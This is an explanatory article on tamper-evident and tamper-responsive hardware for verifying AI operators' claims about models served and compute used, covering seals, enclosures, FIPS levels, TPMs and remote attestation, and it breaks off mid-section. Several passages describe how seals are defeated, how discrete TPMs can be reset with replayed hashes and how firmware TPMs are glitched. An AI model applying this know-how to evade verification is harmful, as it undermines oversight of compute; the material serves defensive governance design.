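# Tamper-evident hardware for AI systems and the feasibility of custom silicon

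## What an AI operator may have to prove, and to whom

Tamper-evident hardware is built so that interference leaves a trace an inspection can find. For AI, this includes chips, enclosures and monitoring devices that let the operator of an AI system support a claim about what the system ran to someone who has no reason to take the operator's word for it. In the literature, the operator making the claim is called the prover and the party who wants evidence for it is called the verifier, both terms borrowed from cryptography. The prover usually cannot give the verifier free access to the machines, because they also hold information the prover wants to keep private.

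The difficulty of proving a claim depends heavily on who makes it and who must be convinced. It is much easier for a company to prove to customers which model answered them than for a state to prove to a rival that it ran no forbidden training.

### Three claims

Most businesses that build on a large language model reach it through an API, an interface that takes in text over the internet and returns text. The provider charges for a named model, but *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes why a different one may answer. A provider that advertises a Llama model with 405 billion parameters can save money by using the 70-billion version, or a quantised copy, which stores each parameter in fewer bits. Sometimes the provider reroutes requests because the right model is busy. Here the provider is the prover and the customer is the verifier. The provider needs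 to keep other customers' traffic secret, along with the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) unless it publishes them. The provider owns the machines or rents them from a cloud firm, and the customer has no physical access to them.

A customer can try to judge from the text alone whether a provider is running the model it claims. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell four models from their quantised copies, but accuracy stayed between 48.7 and 51.7 per cent, about the same as guessing. They also note that a provider can recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a more successful method. The auditor sends 200 ordinary requests, calculates how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it, corrects for legitimate differences in settings, and counts the answers that still look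 unusual. When one request in ten went to a substitute, the method flagged the provider at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. In one of the others, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model on its developer's own platform, the detection rate was zero. The auditor also needs the claimed model's weights to score the answers, so the method can't be used to check a company that keeps its weights private.

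Another route is a signed statement from the hardware itself. Microsoft's Azure cloud already sells a service of this kind. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) says the service runs a model inside an isolated virtual machine and publishes a policy that names the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and its standing instructions.

The second claim is about how much compute was used in training. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic steps) counts as posing systemic risk, and its developer takes on extra duties. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, compared the European rules with a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, and Britain's voluntary scheme, and found that none included an independent technical check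 on reported compute. The developer is the prover and the regulator is the verifier. The developer wants to protect its code, its data and quite possibly the exact compute figure. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose a device beside the chip that could support the claim "trained with less than X total FLOP" without revealing the exact figure. The developer or its cloud provider has physical access to the hardware. If a cloud provider is involved, its billing records give the regulator a second source, but Ansari notes that they miss hardware the developer owns and work it placed with another provider.

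The claim that one state makes to another is the hardest to support because it involves proving a negative. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits it into two parts, that the state's declared uses of large-scale compute comply with the rules and that it has no undeclared ones. The prover has weights, code and training data to protect, and some of the work may be military. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya), a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, assumes the worst of both sides. The prover is a government colluding with all its domestic companies, and the verifier is another such bloc that is willing to use the inspection to steal the prover's secrets. The machines are on the prover's territory, guarded by the prover, and the verifier can make only the visits that the agreement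 allows.

A device in a known data centre cannot produce evidence about a hidden data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), a proposal to record the traffic in and out of AI clusters, excludes undeclared hardware for this or a similar reason. Baker and colleagues look partly to whistleblowers and intelligence agencies for evidence about undeclared hardware.

In all three cases, the prover, or a firm it pays, holds the machine. This reverses the usual arrangement in computer security, which protects a machine's owner from attackers elsewhere. The think tank CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) found that chips already for sale have much of the needed functionality, but warned that manufacturers do not typically design these features to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

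### Who might cheat, and when it pays

A remote attacker works through the network or software and never touches the machine. For example, an outsider might break into a server and swap the model without the company's knowledge.

An owner who cheats covertly has the machine in their own building, with tools and plenty of time, but must make it look untouched when an inspector arrives. Owners who cheat openly, such as a state that has left an agreement but kept its chips, don't need to hide their tampering. Evidence of tampering is of little use against them because everyone already knows they are cheating. Only hardware that responds to tampering, for instance by erasing its keys or disabling the chip, could still hinder them.

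CNAS similarly distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings, and suggests that tamper evidence may be enough where somebody can inspect the hardware occasionally. Ansari instead classifies adversaries by resources, as commercial actors, non-state groups or nation-states. An adversary's resources don't determine how much it cares about secrecy, since a very capable state may strongly want to hide its cheating, while a small smuggling ring may not mind being discovered afterwards.

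The cheater who matters most for tamper-evident equipment is the covert one, who is willing to cheat but only if nobody catches them. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010), first written in 2007, formalized this idea before the AI debate. Aumann and Lindell wanted a middle ground between two standard assumptions in cryptography, that parties follow the rules but snoop, or that they will do anything at all. Protocols that could withstand the second kind of party existed, but few ran efficiently enough for practical use. Aumann and Lindell thought that many companies and governments were covert cheaters.

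Their definition contains a number ε, the deterrence factor, greater than 0 and at most 1. If a strategy lets a party cheat successfully with probability *p*, the honest parties must catch that party with probability at least ε × *p*. In one of their constructions, one party prepares several scrambled copies of a computation. The other party opens all but one, chosen at random, to check them, and then uses the unopened copy. A party that spoils a single copy escapes detection only if that copy is the one left unopened. With a second safeguard set to match the number of copies, ε is about 0.9 for ten copies and 0.5 for three.

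Cankaya carries this over to agreements between states and puts the deterrent as a product. Cheating does not pay when

chance of detection × cost of getting caught > expected gain.

(Aumann and Lindell speak more loosely, of a risk that the party weighs against the benefits.) Suppose that a secret training run would gain the prover 10 units and exposure would lose it 100. The verifier then needs a detection chance above 10 per cent. Suppose also that one workload in a thousand is forbidden, and that the verifier examines random workloads from a record the prover cannot edit. After *n* samples, the chance of having examined at least one forbidden workload is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which passes 10 per cent at 106 samples. Cankaya considers covert adversaries far cheaper to defend against than open ones because the verifier needs to catch only one forbidden workload. This calculation assumes that the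 verifier recognises every forbidden workload it examines. If it recognises only half of them, it needs roughly twice as many samples.

The penalty for getting caught is probably the weakest term. Cankaya points out that a hash mismatch doesn't show whether the cause was an evasion attempt, a bug in the checking software or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. If the prover can convincingly blame a malfunction, the penalty might fall from 100 to 20, which raises the required detection chance to 50 per cent and the sample to 693. But a verifier who treats every glitch as a violation will wreck the agreement with false alarms. Cankaya proposes learning the typical errors in advance and agreeing on a procedure of increasing disclosure that ends in a finding of either malice or accident, but the draft leaves that procedure open. Cryptographers have a neater solution for their own setting. In *Calling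 Out Cheaters*, the honest party gets a proof of the cheating that it can publish and that nobody can fabricate to frame an innocent party. The paper argues that fear of public humiliation or legal consequences then makes even a small ε sufficient. It is much less clear whether anything comparable can exist for a scratched seal.

The chance of detection is uncertain too. A prover can build a replica of the monitoring equipment, rehearse in private, and go ahead only with an attack that has worked reliably. The inequality also doesn't help if the prover believes the gain will outgrow any penalty, which a state might conceivably believe about a decisive lead in AI. A company that saves a little on each request and stands to lose its customers is much easier to deter.

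### Hashes, signatures and the parts of a server

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash, and nobody can in practice find two files with the same hash. Under SHA-256, a widely used function, "hello" gives a hash that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello" gives one that begins 185f8db3. A developer can give a regulator the hash of a model file today and show the file itself next year. If the file's hash then differs from the original, it is not the same file. Until the file is shown, the hash reveals nothing useful about it, provided that the content is hard to guess. A regulator could hash every plausible compute figure until one matched, so the developer adds random digits to short secrets before hashing them. Cankaya's design relies throughout on sending hashes out of the data centre while keeping the traffic they describe inside.

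A digital signature ties a message to a key. The signer holds a private key and gives out a matching public one. A chip might sign the message "I started firmware version 7". Anyone with the public key can confirm the signature, and if somebody changes the 7 to an 8, the check fails. The check shows that a holder of the private key signed the message, so a thief who copies the key out of the chip can sign any message and it will pass.

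The verifier also needs to know whose key it is. The manufacturer states this in a signed certificate, for example "this public key belongs to accelerator number 1234". The verifier must then trust the manufacturer and, indirectly, everybody who handled the chip early on. Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains* counts as many as ten parties who may gain access to a chip during packaging, testing and similar steps before the buyer receives it.

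Firmware is the low-level software a device runs to control its hardware, and it starts before the operating system. If an accelerator's firmware reports how many operations the chip has performed, someone who can replace the firmware can make it report half as many.

A customer's question reaches an AI server through the network interface, which connects the server to other machines. The CPU, the general-purpose processor that runs the operating system, prepares the question and passes it to the accelerator, a chip such as a GPU that does the bulk of the arithmetic. The accelerator reads the model's weights from high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory mounted beside it, and computes the answer piece by piece. The answer then goes back through the CPU and out through the network interface. A monitor at the network interface can record the question and the answer but cannot directly observe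 the arithmetic in between.

### Four questions about one machine

Discussions of "verified" AI hardware often conflate four questions: whether the device is genuine, what software started on it, what it then computed, and whether anyone has opened the box. Each question requires different evidence, and an operator can have good evidence for one and poor evidence for another.

On a developer's training server, a certificate shows that the accelerator is genuine, and a signed report of the firmware and software hashes shows that an approved training program started. But the start-up report is the same whether that program runs for a week or three months, on permitted or forbidden data. To learn what computation ran, the verifier needs evidence from the run itself.

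External measurements can verify only part of what an operator claims. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) examines a verifier who compares readings from a trustworthy power meter with the operator's declared workload. The analysis has to assume that the declared work ran, because a power meter cannot confirm it, and leaves that check to other methods, such as rerunning the computation. In *Training Witnesses* (2026), the training program interacts with a second program that assembles a checkable record, so the verifier has to trust only some hashing steps that take little compute, rather than the whole compute-intensive run.

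Even a full record of the computation may not be enough, because rules can also concern purpose. Cankaya considers the use of an approved model for a forbidden task the hardest violation to detect. In such a case, the chip is genuine, the software is on the approved list, the seals are intact, and the computation is exactly what the operator declared. To detect the violation, a verifier would have to examine the questions and answers, which the operator most wants to keep private.

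Whether someone has opened the hardware affects all the other questions. Someone who opens a genuine accelerator and extracts its private key can sign reports about software that never ran, and the certificate will still check out. But an intact enclosure doesn't show what ran inside it. For a customer complaining about a swapped model, the risk that the provider will take a chip apart to save on computing costs may be small enough to ignore. A state that relies on signatures from chips in a rival's data centre cannot ignore the risk of tampering.

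## Tamper evidence, tamper resistance and tamper response

A tamper-evident device keeps a trace of interference, and its value depends on how likely an inspector is to notice that trace. A tamper-resistant device increases the time, skill or money an attacker needs. A tamper-responsive device detects interference as it happens and reacts, usually by erasing its secrets and in some designs by destroying itself. The response is useful only if it finishes before the attacker gets what they want.

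A device can have one of these properties and lack the others. Sealing tape shows evidence of tampering but hardly slows anyone down, and a safe can resist a drill for hours yet show no sign of entry by a thief who knows the combination. Johnston (2005), in *Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals*, objects to the term "tamper-proof" because nobody can prove that a device is invincible. He adds that a seal nobody could tamper with could not leave evidence of tampering.

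An ordinary repair illustrates the differences. Suppose a coolant connector leaks in a server tray, a shallow metal drawer that holds a few accelerators and their supporting parts. A technician has to open the lid to fix it.

If the tray has only a seal, the technician breaks it, and the next inspector finds a broken seal and a matching entry in the repair log. The inspector then knows the tray was opened, but can't tell whether the technician only replaced the connector or also attached something to the board. To find out, the inspector needs photographs of the board from before and after the repair, or a colleague who watched it and fitted a new seal. If the tray has only a hardened lid and lock to resist tampering, the repair takes longer and may leave no record.

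If the tray is tamper-responsive, opening the lid erases the accelerators' private keys. The accelerators can still compute but can no longer sign reports, so someone the verifier trusts has to examine the tray and issue new keys. If the response destroys the chips instead, the operator loses several working accelerators by opening the tray to fix a leaking connector. A service code that suspends the response would avoid this, but anyone who stole the code could open the tray without triggering the response.

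### Claims about the past and promises about the future

In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) consider tamper evidence sufficient for verifying past use, as long as nobody could tamper with a large number of devices unnoticed. Suppose an operator claims that 10,000 accelerators ran only declared work over the last three months, and supports this with signed reports from the chips. The verifier inspects the enclosures at the end of the period, so the hardware doesn't have to respond when someone opens one. If the enclosures are intact, the verifier accepts the reports. If someone has opened 50 of them, the verifier discards what those 50 chips signed since the last clean inspection and demands an explanation.

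If an operator promises not to train a model above some size next year, a broken seal may show that it removed the controls, but by then it may have finished the model. The promise is enforceable only if the accelerator stops working before anyone can remove the controls. Erasing the signing key is not enough, because a chip without a key can still do the arithmetic of a training run. Petrie and Aarne therefore want the tamper response to disable the accelerator permanently when the guarantee concerns future use.

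Ansari argues that hardware for AI governance should aim for tamper-evident assurance, comparable to that of International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspections, rather than absolute tamper-proofing. This standard seems right for verifying claims about the past made by a party that fears exposure. It doesn't address a state that might withdraw from an agreement and keep its chips.

A tamper response that disables hardware also creates a risk for the owner. A rival who could trigger the response remotely could shut down a data centre. To prevent this, Petrie and colleagues keep the detection and response circuits separate from the guarantee processor, the auditable chip that would share the enclosure. False alarms are also expensive. If one enclosure in a thousand misfired each year, a site with 100,000 enclosures would lose 100 a year without any attack.

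### Seals and cameras

The longest record of tamper evidence under attack comes from Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory where Roger Johnston and his colleagues assessed seals for government and industry. *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices* (Johnston and Garcia, 1996) covers 94 designs, including adhesive tapes, metal cables, bolts and three electronic seals, all of which the team defeated. A seal counted as defeated if someone reached what it protected without leaving evidence that the seal's usual inspection could detect. Across 132 demonstrated defeats, one practised person took 4.3 minutes on average, with times ranging from 3 seconds to 125 minutes. The average cost was $56 and the highest was $750.

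Larger samples gave much the same result. *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) described 289 attacks on 198 seals, and again every seal failed. *Vulnerability Assessments of Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) brought the total to 244 designs. The median attack took 43 seconds at the container (mean 1.4 minutes) and required $5 worth of tools and supplies (mean $78). Repeating an attack on another seal cost a median of 9 cents (mean 62 cents), and the team needed a median of 12 minutes to think of a successful attack (mean 2.3 hours). The means are higher because a few seals were much harder to defeat than the rest. Across 393 attacks, each extra dollar in a seal's price was associated with only about a quarter of a second more work for the attacker.

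These results are a problem for the comparison with the IAEA, since about 19 per cent of the 244 designs played a role in nuclear safeguards. The results do have limits. The times cover only a practised attacker's work at the container, not getting past any guards or cameras. The seals are at least twenty years old. The team was also promoting seals of its own design, which gave it some reason to stress the failings of others. On the other hand, the attackers were a small group using cheap and simple methods, and a state would have far more resources.

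Much of the weakness came from how people used the seals. *Defeating Existing Tamper-Indicating Seals*, a 2008 page from Argonne National Laboratory, where Johnston worked next, reports that 60 per cent of attacks had simple and inexpensive countermeasures. Many of these changed how staff install and inspect a seal rather than the seal itself. Another 27 per cent had countermeasures that were feasible but less simple or cheap. Inspectors did better when they knew the likely attacks and had seen examples.

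For a data centre, the total time needed to defeat the seals matters more than the time per seal. At the 2006 mean of 1.4 minutes, one person could get past 1,000 seals in about 23 hours, not counting any work on the electronics underneath. Petrie and Aarne accept that attackers can beat some older seals, but think it would probably be difficult to tamper with a large fraction of a data centre's accelerators undetected. The seals alone don't give much support for that view. The electronics work would take longer, and somebody would have to stand at each rack while doing it, so cameras would help detect it. Data centres typically have cameras already, but these belong to the operator, so the verifier needs its own or at least a recording that the operator cannot edit.

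Seals also face a problem specific to treaties. Johnston, Warner and colleagues (2005), in *Nuclear Safeguards and Security*, point out that the inspected state may let inspectors only watch while its own staff fit and remove the seals. Few seals, if any, were designed for use where the installer might cheat.

An ordinary seal has to preserve the evidence that it was opened until an inspector arrives, which gives the attacker time to hide or erase that evidence. Johnston and colleagues propose reversing this with "anti-evidence". The verifier stores a secret in the seal at the start, and opening the seal erases the secret. Their prototype, the Time Trap, cost less than $8 in parts. When it detects an opening, it displays the time and a code for that minute, which only the verifier can predict, and erases the codes for all later times.

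In the tray repair, a technician who opens the lid at 1:22 pm should see 1:22 and the correct code for that day. If somebody had opened the tray a week earlier, the device would no longer hold that day's code, and a counterfeit device would never have held it. The method depends on the sensor detecting the opening. Johnston expected that people would always be able to defeat any kind of seal.

### Meshes, keys and batteries

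Tamper-responsive enclosures apply the same idea to cryptographic keys. A common sensor is a conductive mesh, a fine wire that winds back and forth through the walls of the enclosure. A circuit continuously measures the mesh's resistance or capacitance, which changes if the mesh is cut or pierced. Petrie and Aarne also mention a radio method that detects changes in how signals travel inside the enclosure, though its developers had tested their prototype only with metal probes. Other sensors can detect lasers, radiation, abnormal voltages and sudden temperature changes. Several sensors can each trigger the response on their own, so that an attacker cannot prevent it by disabling a single part.

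The sensors need power even when someone unplugs the machine, so the enclosure needs a battery. The designer must decide what the device does when that battery runs down. Erasing the keys would make a forgotten battery look like an attack, but keeping them would let an attacker wait for the battery to run down before opening the enclosure.

When a sensor detects a breach, the device erases its private key and any confidential data. The verifier must learn of the breach, or the operator could keep using the compromised machine. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator send a frequent "all OK" signal and that somebody investigate any device that stops sending it. The operator could hide a breach by blocking an ordinary alarm, but the verifier would notice if the "all OK" signal stopped. Johnston and colleagues had proposed the same method for nuclear material in transit, using a few unpredictable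 bits a minute.

A physically unclonable function, or PUF, can work without the battery. It measures small physical differences that arise when a part is made and turns the measurements into a key. In most PUFs the part is a piece of memory on a chip, but it could be the enclosure. The device would derive its key from the electrical properties of a mesh in the wall. Damage to the wall would change those properties and so destroy the key, without the device having to detect the break-in or erase anything. The device could then neither sign reports nor decrypt its stored data.

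Generating a key from a PUF can take seconds, but some attacks call for a reaction within milliseconds, so Petrie and Aarne would pair a PUF with active sensors. The key is also exposed inside the chip while the device is using it. A PUF that can produce many different keys reduces this exposure, but stored data needs the same key each time.

Using the PUF to disable an accelerator poses a larger problem. Losing the key stops the chip only if the key unlocked something the chip cannot run without, such as its firmware. An attacker who gets one unencrypted copy of that firmware, perhaps from a manufacturer's employee, could use it to revive every chip of that type.

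A more direct way to disable a chip is to damage it physically. Capacitors that charge during normal operation could release a destructive surge, and a manufacturer or third party could probably add them to existing accelerators. Antifuses are tiny connections that a high voltage closes permanently, and closing thousands or millions of them throughout the chip would make it useless. Only the chip's designer can add them. Petrie and Aarne also list nanothermite, which would burn critical parts of the chip, but describe it as more experimental.

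### The FIPS 140-3 levels

Enclosures of this type are already on the market for cryptographic devices, the small computers that guard the keys of banks and governments. The American standard for them is FIPS 140-3, where FIPS stands for Federal Information Processing Standard. It has four levels:

| Level | Physical protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing beyond ordinary production-grade parts |
| 2 | Tamper evidence |
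| 3 | Barriers that make access to secrets difficult, and erasure when the device detects tampering |
| 4 | Active tamper measures, for places where nobody can guarantee physical security |

The description of Level 4 is based on *FIPS 140-3 Level 4 Is No Longer Just for Governments* by Utimaco, which makes such devices. It fits an accelerator in the prover's own building well. But the levels are about protecting secrets, so a device can meet Level 4, the highest, by erasing its keys, even if it has no way to destroy a processor.

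In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four Level 4 devices on sale, from IBM and a smaller firm, Private Machines. They knew of no public break of these devices, although someone had broken an older IBM model. Their count is now out of date because such devices were certified under the previous version of the standard, FIPS 140-2. *Certificate #4558*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists an end date of 21 September 2026 for the Level 4 certification of one IBM 4770 card. NIST had announced that it would move all remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates to a historical list after that day. The move reflects the age of the standard and does not indicate that anyone has broken the device.

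Replacement certificates have been slow to arrive. On 30 November 2026, NIST's *Modules In Process List* still showed two versions of the IBM 4770 under review for FIPS 140-3. Private Machines' newer device, the ENFORCER R2, was waiting for review in September 2025, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*, but was not among the entries NIST displayed in November 2026. It may have passed, the company may have withdrawn it, or it may be one of nine entries that NIST withholds. The list does not give security levels and omits devices that have already passed, so the number of Level 4 devices with a valid certificate today is uncertain and may well be lower than four.

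### Heat, coolant and repairs

AI accelerators are harder to enclose than these devices, mostly because of heat. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, about as much as a small electric heater. Most data centres cool their chips with fans, but denser systems such as Nvidia's NVL72, a rack with 72 accelerators, pipe liquid directly to the chips.

The protective layer can run between the chip and its cooling plate, but it must then be very thin and conduct heat extremely well. If the enclosure surrounds the cooling plate too, the heat has to get out some other way. For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest a metallised foam that lets air through but blocks any straight path inside, with radio sensing to detect changes in its shape. For liquid cooling, the pipes could pass through the enclosure wall, or a sealed loop inside could transfer heat to a second loop outside through a heat exchanger.

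Parts also fail. If each accelerator had a 5 per cent chance per year of needing a repair (an invented figure), a tray of four would have about a 19 per cent chance of needing to be opened in a year, and a rack of 72 about a 98 per cent chance. Every opening requires a new seal, an inspection or a set of keys. An operator could instead install spare accelerators and leave the broken ones in place. Petrie and Aarne expect this to work better in the NVL72, where the accelerators connect through a central hub, than in Google's grid of TPUs, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between its neighbours. Four spares in a rack of 72 would add more than 5 per cent to the number of accelerators. Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that developers would accept 1 to 2 per cent of extra cost in normal conditions and 5 per cent if regulations required it.

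The size of the enclosure therefore involves a trade-off between security, repairs and speed of deployment:

| Boundary | Advantages | Disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | Repairs elsewhere leave it closed; reaching the circuits probably takes specialised laboratory equipment | Needs the manufacturer's help; heat must cross the boundary; data leaving the chip needs encryption |
| Board | Also protects the parts around the chip; tray repairs can leave it closed | Has to fit each board design and its cooling |
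| Tray | Can follow a standard size; links between its accelerators stay inside | Even a leaking connector means opening it |
| Rack | Less dependent on the accelerator's design; protects many links at once | Something inside will often need repair; one breach exposes every accelerator |
| Building | No change to the hardware; ordinary repairs continue | Staff work inside the boundary every day, so everything rests on guards, cameras and records |

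A chip-level boundary would spare the technician in the coolant example most of the trouble, because replacing a connector would not disturb it. But it will take the longest to become available. A tray or rack enclosure could be ready sooner, and could later serve as an outer layer that keeps tools away from a protected chip. But Petrie and Aarne think nation-state attackers can probably compromise the best current enclosures. They could not estimate how much it would cost such an attacker to compromise each additional device. Whether a state could alter ten accelerators or ten thousand depends on that cost.

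### How many devices to inspect

A verifier cannot open and examine every accelerator in a large data centre, but it can pick some at random, just as it can sample workloads from a record. If the prover has altered a fraction *f* of the devices and the verifier inspects *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one altered device is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If 1 per cent of the devices have been altered, inspecting 300 at random gives about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. If only 0.1 per cent have been altered, the chance falls to about 26 per cent, and raising it to 95 per cent takes nearly 3,000 inspections. Sampling therefore works best against cheating that needs many devices, such as a large secret training run. In a data centre with 100,000 accelerators, 0.1 per cent is 100 devices, which is too few to rival the site's main workload but perhaps enough for something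 smaller.

The formula treats each inspection as an independent draw from a very large group. At a smaller site, where the verifier never picks the same device twice, the chance of detection is slightly better. The verifier also has to choose the devices itself and give the operator no time to swap them.

Like the calculation for sampling workloads, this one assumes perfect recognition. If inspectors recognise only half of the altered devices they examine, at random, *f* in the formula becomes *f*/2. With 300 inspections, the chance of detecting at least one altered device then falls from 95 to about 78 per cent when 1 per cent of devices are altered, and from 26 to about 14 per cent when 0.1 per cent are.

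Legitimate repairs make tampering harder to recognise because they also involve opening trays. Suppose that since the last visit technicians have opened one tray in twenty for repairs and someone has altered 1 per cent of trays. A sample of 300 trays will then contain about 15 opened for repairs and about 3 opened illegitimately. An inspector who accepts every entry in the repair log will miss any alteration made under cover of a repair.

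Inspectors' failures to recognise tampering may also not be independent of one another. A prover that has rehearsed on identical equipment will use one method on all its devices, and that method either fools the inspectors or doesn't. If there is a 50 per cent chance that it fools them every time, the chance of detection with 1 per cent of devices altered is half of 95 per cent, or about 48 per cent, and more inspections of the same kind cannot raise it above 50 per cent. For the seals in the Los Alamos studies, with the inspections then in use, the chance of detection would have been close to zero. A verifier in this position would gain more from a different kind of inspection, such as taking a few randomly chosen devices apart in its own laboratory, than from thousands more inspections of the same seal.

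## Trusted platform modules, remote attestation and location checks

An intact seal does not show what software is running behind it. The machine has to report that itself, and whoever controls its software may also control the report. If a regulator queries a server for its operating system, a modified operating system can return the name of the approved one.

The usual solution is for a smaller program that started earlier to check each program before it runs. Nothing checks the first component in this chain, which is called the root of trust. The verifier assumes that it behaves correctly, and every later check depends on that assumption. The root of trust is often a small amount of code that the manufacturer fixes permanently in a chip, together with a private key that should never leave the chip.

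Flashbots describes a common practice called key injection, in which somebody generates a chip's secret key outside the chip and then burns it in. That person can keep a copy. A chip can instead generate its own key from electrical noise, but a physical attacker may still be able to read the fuses that store it, because blown fuses are relatively large. A few projects publish most of their root-of-trust designs so that outsiders can check them, but most designs are closed.

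### Secure boot and measured boot

A server starts in stages. Firmware on the main board prepares the hardware and loads a boot loader, which loads the operating system. Under secure boot, each stage checks the digital signature on the next one and runs it only if the signature is valid. Under measured boot, each stage computes a hash of the next one, called a measurement, and stores it where later software cannot erase it. It then runs the next stage whatever the hash is.

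Secure boot helps an owner keep intruders out. It is much less useful to a verifier who distrusts the owner, because on most servers the owner can switch it off or add keys. It also accepts old signed versions with known flaws unless somebody has revoked them. Measured boot records what starts without blocking it, and the record can reveal an old version or a key the owner added. This is enough for a regulator who only wants to know what started, but preventing forbidden software from starting also requires secure boot with keys the owner doesn't control.

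### The register in a trusted platform module

On most servers, the place that later software cannot erase is a trusted platform module (TPM), a small standardised security processor. It keeps measurements in registers, which go back to a fixed starting value when the machine restarts. Software cannot write a value of its choice into the registers that record the start-up. It can only submit a measurement, and the TPM then updates the register by the rule

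new = H(old || measurement),

where H is a hash function such as SHA-256 and || means joining two values end to end. Each new value therefore depends on everything submitted before it.

To make the effect easier to follow, the table below uses small numbers and replaces the hash with a toy rule: multiply the old value by 7, add the measurement, and keep the remainder after dividing by 101. The register starts at 0. In the second start-up, somebody has altered the boot loader, which changes its measurement from 45 to 46.

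| Stage | Approved measurement | Register | Measurement with altered boot loader | Register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Boot loader | 45 | 28 | 46 | 29 |
| Operating system | 30 | 24 | 30 | 31 |

The operating system is identical in both cases, but the final value is 31 instead of 24. The altered boot loader cannot remove its own measurement, because the firmware submitted it before the boot loader ran. But it could submit a false measurement of the next stage. Under the toy rule, submitting 23 instead of 30 would bring the register back to 24. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find a measurement that does this.

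The final value alone doesn't show which stage changed, so the machine also keeps a log of every measurement. The log can sit in ordinary memory, because a verifier recomputes the register's value from it and the result won't match if anyone has edited an entry. TPMs in ordinary PCs and servers have 24 registers, so measurements of the firmware, settings and operating system's loader can go into separate ones. A routine firmware update then changes only some of the registers.

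The method doesn't measure the first code that runs, so an altered version of that code could load a modified boot loader and still submit 45. Some processors check the first code against a key fixed in their own silicon, which moves the root of trust from the main board into the processor. The method also misses some attacks after start-up, because an attacker who exploits a bug in an approved program while it is running changes what the machine does without changing any register.

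### Separate chips and firmware TPMs

A TPM receives hashes of the server's software from the main processor instead of reading the software itself. It can't check that the hashes are correct, so an attacker could target the connection between the processor and the TPM.

A discrete TPM is a separate chip on the main board. Its maker can harden it against physical attack, and it shares no circuits with the far more complicated processor. But the hashes often reach it over exposed wires. An attacker with physical access to the board may be able to reset the TPM while the server is running altered software, then send it the hashes from a start-up with the approved software, so that its registers hold the approved values. An attacker can also unsolder the chip and move it to another machine.

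A firmware TPM is a program running in a protected part of the main processor, so it has no exposed wires and nobody can unsolder it separately. But it depends on the processor's defences, and researchers have extracted secrets from some AMD firmware TPMs by briefly disturbing the processor's supply voltage. These attacks require access to the machine, which the prover normally has.

Even an uncompromised TPM covers only the host, meaning the CPU and the software that starts on it. On an AI server, the TPM's registers can show that an approved operating system started and, if the operator configures this, which programs the system loaded afterwards. They don't record the commands those programs send to the accelerators, so they can't show what the accelerators computed.

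### Remote attestation, step by step

Remote attestation turns the registers into evidence for somebody elsewhere. A regulator who wants to know what started on a developer's server would go through these steps:

1. The regulator sends a challenge, a long random number it has never used before.
2. The TPM signs a report that contains the challenge and the current register values.
3. The server returns the report with its start-up log and certificates.
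4. The regulator uses the manufacturer's certificate to confirm that the signing key belongs to a genuine TPM, and checks that the manufacturer hasn't revoked it.
5. The regulator confirms that the report contains the right challenge, recomputes the registers from the log, and compares the log with reference values, which are the hashes of approved software.
6. The regulator decides whether to accept the server. It might, for example, tolerate firmware one version out of date but reject an unknown operating system.

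Without the challenge, the operator could save a report and send it again after changing the software. The challenge shows that the TPM signed the report recently, but the measurements in it may be months old because they date from when the server last started.

Step 4 is slightly more complicated in a real TPM. The manufacturer certifies one key, and the TPM signs reports with another, so that different services cannot easily track the same machine. An extra exchange shows that both keys are in the same TPM.

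RFC 9334, a 2023 document from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, gives names to the parties:

| Role in RFC 9334 | Task | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | The developer's server |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's hardware and keys | The TPM's manufacturer |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the expected hashes | The firms that wrote the firmware and operating system |
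| Verifier | Compares the evidence with the reference values and a policy | The regulator's own software, or an outside service |
| Relying party | Acts on the result | The regulator |

"Verifier" has a narrower meaning here than in the debate about AI agreements, where it means the party that wants the evidence, even if another party does the technical checking.

RFC 9334 also describes two routes for the evidence. In the "passport" model, the device sends its evidence to a checking service, receives a signed result and shows that result to anyone who asks. In the "background-check" model, the relying party receives the evidence and passes it to a checking service. The process Flashbots describes for commercial secure hardware follows the passport model. The manufacturer builds a database of public keys during production, and an attestation service issues a certificate to any device whose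 signature and firmware pass its checks. Users have to assume that the service won't issue false certificates. For its secure enclaves, Intel designs and makes the chip and runs the service.

A state checking a rival's data centre would presumably want to use the background-check model, with checking software it wrote itself. It would still need the manufacturer's certificates and, for closed firmware, the manufacturer's reference values. A matching hash shows that the firmware is the version the manufacturer published, but that version could still contain a flaw or a hidden function.

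### How an accelerator vouches for itself

An accelerator has its own firmware and start-up process, so it can have its own root of trust. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have had one that supports remote attestation since the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Each GPU holds a unique private key from manufacture, and Nvidia signs a certificate for the matching public key.

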